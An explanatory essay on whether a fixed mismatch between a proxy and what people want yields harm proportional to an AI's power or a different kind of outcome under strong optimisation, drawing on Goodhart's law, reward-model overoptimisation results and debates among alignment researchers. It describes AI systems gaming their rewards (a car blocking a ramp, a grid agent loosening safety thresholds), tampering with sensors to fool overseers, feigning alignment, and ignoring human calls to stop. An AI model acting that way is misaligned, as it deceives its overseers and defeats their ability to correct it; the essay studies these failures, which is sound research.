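# Does a small misalignment grow in proportion to an AI's power, or does strong optimisation lead to a different kind of behaviour?

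## What is in dispute when a proxy is optimised harder

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody can fully specify what people want, so engineers train a system on something they can score, such as ratings from human reviewers, and hope that high scores bring what they care about. The match is never exact, and researchers disagree about what happens to the mismatch as systems grow more capable. On the *fixed-angle view*, a small mismatch stays small, and the harm it does grows in proportion to the system's power. (The "angle" is between two arrows in a space of outcomes, one for what people want and one for what the system pursues.) On the *regime-change view*, enough power makes the system behave in a different kind of way, and the mismatch in the weak system no longer predicts how good or bad the result will be. Arguments for both views appear in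 many texts, and neither label belongs to a particular author.

The problem is older than AI. Schools want pupils to know things, and exam scores are a decent indicator of what pupils know. The New Republic's *Settling Scores* quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who agreed that this holds under "conditions of normal teaching" but argued that scores lose their value as indicators once they become the goal of teaching. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* argues that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to tests with less riding on them, and cites Chicago in support, where mathematics scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations (12 percentile points) between 1993 and 2000.

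Suppose a school gets better and better at raising exam scores. At first it teaches the syllabus more carefully, and pupils learn more. Then it drills past papers and stops teaching anything that isn't on the exam. With enough control over the exam, it could fill in the answers itself. Scores rise at every stage. The dispute is about what happens to the pupils' knowledge, and whether anyone could have predicted it from the early stages.

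### The terms

The *true objective* is what the designers, or the people a system affects, want, which in this example is knowledge. An outcome's *true value* is how much of the true objective it achieves. The *proxy* is the measure or goal that the optimiser pursues instead, here the exam score. The *mismatch* is the difference between the true objective and the proxy, and in both views it stays fixed while power grows. The *option set* contains every outcome or policy the optimiser can reach, and the *proxy optimum* is the option in that set with the highest proxy score.

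A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, write it as a function that assigns a probability to each action in each state of the world. A school's policy covers what the school does with weak pupils, with strong ones and in the month before the exam.

A mismatch can arise in two ways. Designers may choose the wrong reward, the number that training pushes a system to increase. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a traffic controller that should cut both commuting time and emissions, but whose reward puts too little weight on emissions. Or the reward may be right and training may still instil a different goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes one form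 of this, proxy alignment, in which a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal pursues a stand-in for the objective its training rewarded. Better rewards do not rule this out because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, finite feedback cannot guarantee that a system learns the intended objective. In both cases the optimiser pursues something other than the true objective, so the same question arises about what happens as it becomes more powerful.

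*Optimisation power* is how far an optimiser can raise its proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalises this with a number k. At k = 0, each outcome has the probability it had before optimisation. As k grows, the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on outcomes whose proxy score is close to the maximum. One such optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each outcome x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is its proxy score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two outcomes start out equally likely and have proxy scores of 0.5 and 0.6, the second is about 2.7 times as likely as the first at k = 10 and about 22,000 times as likely at k = 100. The definition doesn't involve true value, so it cannot settle the dispute on its own.

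Power can grow in different ways that the literature often lumps together. An optimiser can search harder over the same options. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by having a language model write n answers to a question and keeping the one that scored highest on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Raising n doesn't change which answers are possible. An optimiser can also command more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent whose proxy includes only some of the things people care about, and which shifts resources to those things from everything else, as a school might shift hours from music to arithmetic.

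Finally, an optimiser can gain new options. Pan and colleagues let a simulated car choose its acceleration in finer steps, and found that the proxy stayed roughly constant while true value fell. If power meant the ability to raise the proxy, the car would have gained almost no power from this change. They instead define power as the effective range of policies an agent can search, which depends on its size, its training time, its actions and what it can observe. The definition matters to the dispute because a longer search over old options can only find what was already available, whereas a new option may be one nobody has compared with the true objective.

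### Five curves

A graph of true value against power could take at least five shapes. The *shortfall* in the table is the true value of the best available option minus that of the option the optimiser chose.

| Curve | What happens to true value as power grows | View it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Keeps rising, with a growing shortfall | Fixed-angle |
| Levelling off | Stops rising short of its maximum | Either |
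| Rise then fall | Peaks, then declines | Mostly regime-change |
| Sudden drop | Falls sharply at some threshold | Regime-change |
| Return to average | Ends at the level of an option picked at random | Regime-change, in a strong form |

If a test score's error is pure noise, a pupil's expected knowledge rises steadily with the score. Suppose the score equals knowledge plus an independent error, both with bell-curve distributions. In the formula Gao and colleagues give, the pupil's expected knowledge above the average is the score's excess over its own average, multiplied by Var(knowledge) / (Var(knowledge) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, a score 20 points above average predicts knowledge 10 points above average, and a score 40 above predicts 20. The score overstates knowledge by a growing amount, but the top scorer still has the highest expected knowledge. In *The Strong,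 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that among the very highest scores the correlation between proxy and goal can fall to zero while the expected level of the goal still rises without limit, a case they call benign.

It is harder to interpret true value levelling off. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it weak Goodhart when the goal's expected value stays below some ceiling lower than the goal's maximum. But true value also levels off under a perfect proxy once no better options remain, so an observer can infer little from a plateau without knowing how much value the best option would have delivered.

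Gao and colleagues also found a formula for this rise and fall. Using a larger reward model in place of human judges, they found that true value under best-of-n selection followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. True value peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. They chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. This result is awkward for both views. Past the peak, more optimisation reduced true value, which a fixed-angle picture of steady gains does not predict, but the decline could be predicted from measurements at lower power.

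One cause of the return to average is *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The goal can also fall below its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term strong Goodhart only when optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), use it more loosely, for a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top proxy scores.

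### Sudden and unrelated

Pan and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean a threshold of capability at which an agent's behaviour changes in kind and true value falls sharply. These are two separate claims. In their best-known case, a trained controller drives a car that must merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short average commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged, slowing the other cars a little. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumbered it and no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but average commuting time also rose because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

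The result of that sudden change was still related to the true objective. Most drivers got a faster trip, which is part of what the designers wanted, and a careful comparison of the two formulas could have shown in advance that one parked car barely affects an average of speeds. A gradual change, by contrast, could end in an outcome unrelated to the true objective, if true value drifted back to the average of a random option as power rose. Whether the change is sudden or gradual therefore does not show whether the proxy is still connected with true value.

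The word "unrelated" is also ambiguous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward. The first falls over and lies there, while the second does everything it can to rearrange the world into a state nobody asked for. Neither has any information about what people want, but the second could do far more damage because it is competent.

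### Shortfall from the best, or loss against today

People who argue about whether strong optimisation is harmful often measure harm against different baselines. Suppose the true value of the world today is 50, and the best achievable with present means is 60. A powerful AI then raises the best achievable value to 1,000, but produces only 200 by optimising an imperfect proxy. That is a gain of 150 over today, but the shortfall from the best achievable value has grown from 10 to 800. Both descriptions are correct, but someone who compares the outcome with today will find the focus on the shortfall alarmist.

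Cross and colleagues measure harm as a shortfall from the best possible outcome. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation is sure to leave expected true value at or below η, which can be any level short of that best. So the label can apply even when the resulting world is much better than the present one. They call a proxy simply "catastrophic" if the result is the worst available outcome. They prove that in a continuous world, for any test that tolerates even slight disagreement with the true objective, some catastrophic proxy passes it. The proof adds a thin spike of proxy value at the worst point of the true objective. As they acknowledge, this construction is not very natural, and the theorem does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

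Marklund and colleagues instead judge catastrophe against the designer's position before deploying any AI. They represent that position by "contemporary value", the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective, and they set the cutoff for catastrophe at or below it. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Human operators without any AI would have done better.

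*Value fragility* is the claim that slightly different values, optimised intensely, lead to futures that are poor by each other's standards. Much of the disagreement over it depends on whether those futures are compared with the best achievable one or with today. A future can fall far short of the best achievable and still be no worse than today.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds of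 Goodhart effect.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise along with the goal. In an example from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to a star of six foot three. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In *causal* Goodhart, the optimiser's intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher alters grades without changing how much students learn. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. In a (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

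The first two matter most here. Regressional Goodhart on its own produces the steady rise, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* rates it the most benign of the four types and the hardest to avoid. Extremal Goodhart is close to the regime-change view. In one simple model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it. No amount of data from below the threshold reveals the second constant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly treats extremal Goodhart as the harder of the two to anticipate.

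Harder optimisation of a proxy can reduce true value even if the relationship between the two stays the same. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which the proxy and true value are correlated, each follows a bell curve, and every point beyond a fixed distance from the centre is discarded. The optimiser draws k points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, increasing k raises both the proxy value and the true value of the chosen point. Once k is large enough, the boundary determines the choice and the correlation no longer matters. The chosen point then lies near the edge in the direction of the proxy, where true value is back at its average of zero.

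Gao and colleagues used the four variants of Goodhart's law to explain their curve. Bell-curve noise alone would have produced a steady rise, so it could not explain the fall. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimised answers had become unlike those the reward model was trained on. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that the smooth formulas might stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy on purpose.

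## The case that harm grows in proportion to a fixed mismatch

In the fixed-angle view, each outcome is a point in space, with the present state of the world at the centre. An optimiser with power r can bring about any outcome within distance r of the centre, so its options form a ball that grows with its power. Power here means resources or options, since searching harder doesn't enlarge the ball. The true objective is an arrow pointing out from the centre, and an outcome's true value is how far it lies in that direction, so the present has a true value of zero. The proxy is a second arrow at an angle θ to the first, and an outcome's proxy score is how far it lies in the second arrow's direction.

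### The ball model

An optimiser that pursues only the proxy moves along the proxy arrow to the surface of the ball, where the true value is r cos θ. The best outcome in the ball lies at distance r along the true arrow and is worth r, so the shortfall is r(1 − cos θ). The chosen outcome also lies r sin θ to one side of the true arrow. Real outcomes differ in thousands of ways and would need thousands of dimensions, but the formulas stay the same because two arrows from the same point always share a plane.

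With a mismatch of 10°, the optimiser delivers about 98.5% of the achievable value whether r is one or a million, because the cosine of 10° is about 0.985. At r = 1000, true value is about 985 and the shortfall about 15. At r = 10,000, both are ten times as large. In this model, small improvements in alignment reduce the shortfall more than proportionally, because for small angles it is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. Halving the mismatch to 5° cuts the shortfall at r = 1000 from about 15 to about 4.

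As long as θ is below 90°, more power never leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Even at 60°, a large mismatch, each extra unit of power adds half a unit of true value. At exactly 90°, true value stays at zero however large the ball becomes. (The optimiser in the disc example from *Goodhart Taxonomy* ended up back at the average because its two axes were at right angles and only the way the points were spread linked them.) Past 90°, more power reduces true value from the start.

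So at angles below 90°, the only harm is that the outcome falls short of what a perfectly aligned optimiser would achieve. It is never worse than today's, and nobody in the model has reason to prefer a weaker optimiser.

### When sideways movement has a cost

At θ = 10° and r = 1000, the chosen outcome lies about 174 units to the side of the true arrow, which is more than eleven times the shortfall. This sideways distance represents everything the optimiser changes because the proxy rewards it. In the model so far, people don't mind these changes at all. For a school that pursues exam scores, the changes might be hours of practice in exam technique. One hour does pupils no harm, but with five hours every evening they would lose sleep and friends.

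A small change to the formula captures this. Let true value be x − k·y², where x is the distance along the true arrow, y is the distance to the side, and k is now a constant for how much people mind sideways movement. Squaring y makes small movements nearly free and large ones expensive. At the proxy optimum, true value becomes

r cos θ − k r² sin² θ.

The gain grows with r and the loss grows with r², so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. True value peaks at r = cos θ / (2k sin² θ) and falls back to zero at twice that power. With θ = 10° and k = 0.01, the peak is at about r = 1633. The table compares the two versions of the model for a mismatch of 10°.

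| Power r | Sideways distance | True value if sideways movement is free | True value with k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 17 | 98 | 95 |
| 1000 | 174 | 985 | 683 |
| 1633 | 284 | 1608 | 804 |
| 3266 | 567 | 3216 | 0 |
| 5000 | 868 | 4924 | −2614 |

At r = 10 the two versions are almost impossible to tell apart. By r = 5000, one gives people nearly everything they could have had, while the other leaves them far worse off than if the optimiser had never existed. Harm also grows faster than power. The best outcome in the ball is still worth r, because it involves no sideways movement, so with k = 0.01 a tenfold increase in power, from r = 100 to r = 1000, increases the shortfall about seventyfold, from 4.5 to 317.

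This example shows that true value can rise and then fall without any sudden change in the optimiser's behaviour, since the angle and k stay fixed and the optimiser keeps moving in the same straight line. An observer with precise measurements at r = 10 and r = 100 would find that true value per unit of power had fallen from 0.982 to 0.955, and could calculate from those two numbers where true value would peak. The formula has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to their language models, d(α − βd), with cos θ in place of α and k sin² θ in place of β. This doesn't show that their reward models failed for the same reason, because their d measures something other than the size of an option set, and many curves that rise and fall look like this near the top.

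### How small the mismatch might be

In this picture, optimism depends on θ being small and on people not minding much about whatever lies to the side. Katja Grace argues for something similar in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps she sees in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival.

She starts from the differences between people. Human values occupy a region, since people would probably still disagree after unlimited reflection, and even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future it shapes is no worse in expectation than one shaped by some other human. Grace allows that this could still be a huge loss for a person who would have had some say over the future and whose own values would have made it vastly better. Someone who predicts disaster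 therefore has to say how close an AI's values must be to human ones, not just show that perfect alignment is impossible. Grace points out that nobody knows how close they must be.

She then argues that the distance may be small in practice. An AI that learns from human examples should end up with roughly human goals, and more examples should bring it closer. People also learn many of their values from examples, so the distance may arise in much the same way as ordinary differences between people and be about as large. She worries about one exception, a trained system that has quite different goals, understands its situation and pretends to share its designers' aims until it is free to act. The distance could then be almost anything. Otherwise she finds it hard even to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a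 slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little more about satisfaction relative to joy than it should.

Grace's last argument is about whether human values are fragile, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had claimed. He argued that leaving a single thing out of a description of human values could ruin the future. Without boredom, for instance, the "best" future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this shows what happens when someone leaves out a whole component, and implies little about smaller errors. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never forget the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, somebody writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. She suspects that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009,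 when Yudkowsky wrote, than it does now that machines learn from data.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept part of this in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. Suppose every possible outcome's proxy score is within a small amount ε of its true value. If the best outcome is worth B, its proxy score is at least B − ε. The proxy optimum scores at least as highly, so its true value is at least B − 2ε. The shortfall is therefore at most 2ε, however powerful the AI is. This is even more reassuring than the ball model, in which the gap between proxy score and true value grows with distance from the centre. At an angle of 10°, that gap reaches about 174 for some outcomes at r = 1000.

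They object that they expect training to produce a different kind of mistake. A reward based on human approval might be nearly perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in a few others. In their example, an AI tampers with all the sensors that people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. An outcome that merely looks good then gets the same reward as one that is good, and its ε is enormous. They add that nearly all humans would presumably hate that outcome if they knew about it, which weakens the comparison with human disagreement. Two people who differ by 10° in how they weigh liberty against equality may still agree completely that tampering with the sensors is bad.

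Grace anticipates some of this in a footnote, where she says that the tolerable distance may differ between directions and could be zero in some of them. In the curved formula with k = 0.01, a 10° mismatch does no net damage until r passes 3266. If the 10° mismatch is instead in a direction that people mind a hundred times as much, so that k = 1, true value peaks at r = 16 and is back to zero at r = 33. A single figure for the distance between an AI's values and human ones therefore gives less reason for optimism than it seems to.

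Jenner and Treutlein also point out a more specific weakness in the analogy with faces. An image generator produces typical examples of something it has seen many times, whereas an optimiser looks for the option with the highest score. As of 2022, searching for the image that a face detector rated most highly produced something that wasn't a face. The presence of noses in generated faces is good evidence that θ is small near the centre of the ball, where the training examples are, but it provides little evidence about outcomes that nobody has examples of.

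Grace gives another reason for optimism, which concerns r rather than θ. A player who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become a better player, and an AI with short-term goals would likewise have little reason to take over the universe. In the model, such an AI chooses to stay near the centre, where r is small. Jenner and Treutlein doubt that this helps much. They think that an AI capable of taking over the world could do so within a year, and that controlling the world would serve most goals that span a few years.

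### Worse than the best, or worse than before

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising a proxy almost never achieves as much of the true objective as maximising the true objective directly. This is a tautology, and the difference between the two results is the shortfall in the ball model. The second is that maximising the proxy hard enough makes true value grow more slowly and eventually fall. The definition of a proxy doesn't guarantee this, so expecting it requires further information about the proxy, the true objective or the options.

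*All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a nail factory where the true objective is the number of nails and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A weak optimiser makes more nails, because that is how a nail factory makes straight pieces of metal. As the optimiser gains control over more of the world's metal, the number of straight pieces keeps rising but the number of nails collapses.

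Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an error term, so true value falls exactly when the error worsens by more than the proxy rises. In the factory example, if there are 100 pieces of metal at the start and 95 are nails, the error is −5. If there are 10,000 pieces and 10 nails at the end, the error is −9,990. The proxy has risen by 9,900 and the error has worsened by 9,985, so the factory has lost 85 nails. The same condition gives the 90° threshold for the ball. The proxy rises by r and the error worsens by r(1 − cos θ), which exceeds r only if cos θ is negative.

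A proxy can therefore do damage at great power only if its error grows at least as fast as its score. Armstrong hoped that a machine could use this fact. An agent that considers every error exactly as likely as its opposite will maximise the proxy, because the possible errors cancel out. An agent that also knows that all-out maximisation would do damage can rule out many of those errors, and will choose something more moderate. A reader objected that such an agent would find some other extreme policy that scores nearly as well and that the extra information does not rule out.

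Armstrong constructs a true objective for which the same proxy works better and better, to show that damage is a special case. Suppose people want twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, instead of just nails. That comes to 105 in the small factory, close to the proxy score of 100, and 19,990 in the large one. The construction works for any proxy that eventually does damage. If the original objective rises by s for each unit of proxy, the new one rises by 2 − s. The new objective therefore speeds up whenever the original slows down, and rises more than twice as fast as the proxy once the original starts to fall. Armstrong calls this a reverse Goodhart problem.

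Nobody wants twice the metal minus the nails, but he offers a more natural case. Suppose someone cares about people's average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so pushing the proxy up without limit must eventually push true value up as well. (It could still dip along the way, if helping the worst-off person a little cost everyone else a lot.)

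Several readers thought the nail example was unfair, since the mirror-image objective has the proxy built into it. One suggested that when a proxy and the true objective go together in familiar circumstances, people should expect the link to survive extreme optimisation only if there is a good reason for it. GDP and human flourishing go together today, but nothing guarantees that they would in a world rebuilt to maximise GDP. Average and minimum welfare, by contrast, are linked by arithmetic. Armstrong replied that each objective is twice the proxy minus the other, so neither is much harder to define. If people still expect nails to collapse and not to soar, that expectation comes from something they know about human values, and he thinks it needs an explanation.

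His argument is sound within its limits, and it counts against treating the regime-change view as a theorem about proxies in general. But it supports the fixed-angle view less than it might seem to, because the explanation he asks for isn't hard to find. Metal is limited, and an optimiser rewarded for the number of pieces has no reason to use any of it on heads and points.

Another reader compared the problem to shooting at a target with a rifle aimed one inch too far to the right. Better ammunition brings the shots closer to the wrong point, and the score levels off below the maximum by an amount set by the one-inch error. This is the harmless ε kind of mismatch. In this analogy, serious harm comes when the shooter leaves out a whole dimension, for example by not specifying that the bullet should stop at the target, so that it carries on past it.

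### Whether a wrong sign is a small angle

Geometry can also support a pessimistic argument. Suppose human values consist of ten preferences, each on a scale from −100 to 100. For example, people want cancer, hunger and nuclear war at −100, and long lives and biodiversity at 100. Engineers program these preferences into a superintelligent AI, and each has an independent 2% chance of being entered with the wrong sign. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In the other 18% of cases, the AI might give every human cancer from birth, or reduce life expectancy to 14 years, while getting nearly everything else right.

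One wrong sign moves the AI's ideal world 200 units from the human one. Getting all ten signs wrong moves it about 632 units, the maximum possible, so a mistake in a tenth of the preferences produces nearly a third of the maximum distance. There are 1,023 ways to get at least one sign wrong, and many of the resulting worlds are as far from each other as from the human ideal, so avoiding one terrible future can easily lead to another.

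The mistake looks less alarming when expressed as an angle. If all ten preferences matter equally, the cosine of the angle between the correct values and those with one wrong sign is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which gives about 37°. The angle is not small, but it is far below 90°, and the optimiser still delivers 80% of the achievable value. Leaving one preference out, as in Yudkowsky's example of boredom, gives an angle of only 18° and keeps 95%. The angle from one wrong sign shrinks as the number of preferences grows, from 71° with three preferences to less than 4° with a thousand. With a thousand preferences and a 2% error rate, some wrong signs are practically certain, but the optimiser still keeps 96% of the value on average.

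The 80% figure depends on adding the ten preferences together, so that enough biodiversity makes up for any amount of cancer. It therefore rates a world in which everyone has cancer from birth as 80% as good as a perfect one, which nobody believes. If a world is instead only as good as its worst feature, the same 37° angle produces the worst result available. The pessimist claims that success in one respect can't compensate for failure in another, and the distances between points are not evidence for that.

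Even then, harm grows in proportion to power. With one wrong sign and this stricter way of judging worlds, true value in the ball model falls by about 0.32 for every unit of r, starting at the centre. If a weak system with this fault had any influence over cancer, it would already be making cancer more common, and people would have a good chance of noticing before it became strong. An omission is harder to spot, because a system that ignores cancer does not change the number of cases at first, and does harm only once it begins to take money and staff away from hospitals.

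The 2% figure and the independence of the errors are both assumptions. Some combinations of errors may be impossible, since it is hard to imagine constant nuclear war without any anxiety. Grace's point about learning from data also counts against random errors, because a system trained on millions of examples of people avoiding cancer is unlikely to learn that they want it.

### What the steady gain depends on

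The ball model delivers 98.5% at every scale because true value is linear in it. Ten times the distance along the true arrow is worth ten times as much, and success in one respect never makes people care less about further gains in it. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) uses a robot to show why this matters. The robot's true objective is to spend time on either the left-hand square or the right-hand one, and it thinks left is 51% likely. Suppose it has 100 turns, ignoring travel. If each turn is worth one point, staying on the left gives an expected 51 points and splitting the time gives 50, so the extreme choice is correct. But suppose value has diminishing returns and grows with the square root of time. Staying on the left then gives an expected 5.1 points, while splitting the time gives about 7.1 whichever objective is true, so the extreme choice makes much less sense.

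The model also needs a round option set with the present at its centre. A reader's comment on *All I know is Goodhart* shows what can happen otherwise, even when value is linear. Someone's true objective is x + 2y, but only x has varied in their experience, so they use x as the proxy. They start with x = 2 and y = 10, worth 22, and raising x to 10 brings them to 30. But x and y draw on a shared budget of 20, so pushing x to 20 forces y down to zero, and true value ends at 20, below where it began. The angle between proxy and true objective is about 63°. In a ball centred on the starting point, optimising a proxy at that angle would still have raised true value. Knowing the angle also wouldn't have told them when to stop. If they had been using the whole budget at the start, any increase in x would have been a mistake, and with an unlimited budget they should never have stopped. In option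 sets with flat sides and corners, the angle between the proxy and the boundary matters as well, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains for systems that learn from rewards.

Finally, the angle has to stay the same as the ball grows. In the version where sideways movement lowers true value, the angle widens, even though the formula for true value never changes. The direction that improves true value fastest differs from the proxy's direction by 10° at the centre, 12° at r = 10, 29° at r = 100 and 84° at r = 1000. The angle reaches 90° at r = 1633, where true value peaks. Engineers who measured it at r = 10 would have found it close to 10° and might reasonably have taken it for a constant.

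## The case that strong optimisation leads to unrelated outcomes

In the ball model, a proxy that is 10° off near the centre is 10° off everywhere, so a harder search never reaches a region where the proxy is unusually wrong. People who expect strong optimisation to end badly think real proxies have many such regions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimiser tends to end up in one of them, even though it isn't looking for mistakes. He calls this *Goodhart's curse*.

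### Goodhart's curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopaedia entry that sets out this argument, begins with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The bids are right on average, but the winning bid is probably too high, because it usually takes an upward error to beat the others. Similarly, when an agent estimates the value of many actions and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

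The problem gets much worse if some estimates are less reliable than others. In one of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. On average, the best-looking good action seems to be worth about $12 and the best-looking bad one about $96, so the agent picks a bad action roughly nine times out of ten. With 50 bad actions instead of five, the best-looking one is still worth −$20 but seems to be worth about $205 on average.

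Goodhart's curse is the same effect with a proxy in place of the estimates. The proxy may be right on average for options picked without looking at their scores, but an optimiser picks the highest-scoring option, which may score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. An optimiser that searches harder finds more overrated options and can find smaller loopholes. Yudkowsky stresses that this takes no malice. The optimiser looks only for high scores, and overrated options are unusually common among those, whereas an evil genie would look for the worst outcome that still satisfied the wish.

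He concedes that nobody has yet convincingly explained when the curse applies. It does little harm in the earlier exam example, where knowledge and error both follow bell curves and the top scorer is still the best bet. The example of the ten actions suggests that the curse does serious damage only when the options that the proxy measures least reliably are also poor ones. If the five uncertain actions had also been worth $10, choosing one of them would have done no harm. Jenner and Treutlein's example of an AI that tampers with sensors meets this condition, because human approval is least reliable when people are being fooled, and people don't want to be fooled.

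Yudkowsky gives another example, an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Its best option is to fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. Making people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual, but perhaps only a 10⁻³⁰ fraction of the possible number. Someone who had only seen people become happier would find that smiles and happiness rise together, and would see no sign that a smile-maximising AI would make smiley faces instead.

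One possible remedy is to have the AI treat its goal as an estimate of what people want, and improve the estimate as it learns. Stuart Armstrong hoped that this uncertainty would make an agent more moderate, but Yudkowsky expects the protection to end once the AI has learned enough. In his example, designers define human values by reference to the human brain, but their definition contains a mistake. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say as evidence about its goal, so it listens when they tell it not to kill a cat. Later it scans a brain in molecular detail and works out that giving people heroin best satisfies the designers' definition. By then it has all the information the definition calls for, so people shouting "stop!" gives it no new evidence about its goal.

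The mistake in the definition stayed the same size, but as the AI became more capable, it discovered options where the mistake mattered. This story is a pure example of the regime-change view, but it isn't evidence that real systems would behave this way. An AI could stay so cautious that it never reached the heroin option, but Yudkowsky suspects that it would then hardly act at all, and that its programmers would switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe. He mentions two research directions that would limit the search itself. One is *mild optimisation*, in which a system stops well short of the highest score it could reach, and the other is to keep a system close to things people have already approved.

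### How much a small error costs

Goodhart's curse implies that an optimiser will find the errors in its proxy, but not that those errors will be harmful. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect harm with his separate claim that losing a single component of human values could ruin the future. In a passage that a reader quotes in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of his essay on the subject, he writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", and adds that only some blows do this.

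Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) collects Yudkowsky's examples. Besides a future without boredom, they include a future in which people spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions, and a future that flourishes but contains no conscious beings. As Katja Grace objected, something is completely missing in each case. But Yudkowsky has also claimed more generally that if someone had an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI following it would fall rapidly.

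Changing one of the 8000 bits in a 1000-byte specification leaves 99.99% of it intact, but similar texts can describe very different goals. A single changed character can turn a plus into a minus. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the 1000 bytes even if the ball model were also right about angles, because a small edit to the text could produce a large angle between the goals. We can also infer little from his claim about a system that learns its goal from examples, since training doesn't flip random bits in a text. For such a system, the argument depends on what kinds of errors training produces.

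Another defence of fragility starts from why the things people value go together. In ordinary life, someone who wants people to be happy will usually also give them freedom, because free people tend to be happier. *complexity of value* argues that this stops being true when an agent searches hard enough for alternatives. An agent that cares about happiness but not freedom will give people freedom only until it finds a better way to produce happiness, and it ends up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

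The economist Robin Hanson read all of Yudkowsky's posts leading up to this conclusion and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe must then have been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that humans call the result lucky because they judge it by the values it gave them. To another reader, he compared hoping for a good future without careful aim to hoping to win a lottery, with its "big space, small target, poor aim". The comparison applies to an AI whose goals are picked blindly, but it leaves open how big the target is for an AI whose designers aim at human values and narrowly miss.

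### Expecting the average of a random point

Carlsmith looked for a formal argument that the target is small. The closest he found is extremal Goodhart, in which selection leaves the region where proxy and goal used to go together. In his reconstruction, which he calls imprecise, the proxy and the true objective are similar enough to be correlated among the options open to a weak optimiser. An extreme optimiser searches much harder over a much larger set, where the correlation breaks down. Having the highest possible proxy score then gives no information about an option's true value, so its expected value is just the average for the larger set.

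In the ball model, the true value of a random point is zero on average, because every point is balanced by one on the opposite side of the centre. But at an angle of 10° and a radius of 1000, the point with the highest proxy score has a true value of 985. Under Carlsmith's reconstruction, its true value would be about zero, the same as the average for a random point.

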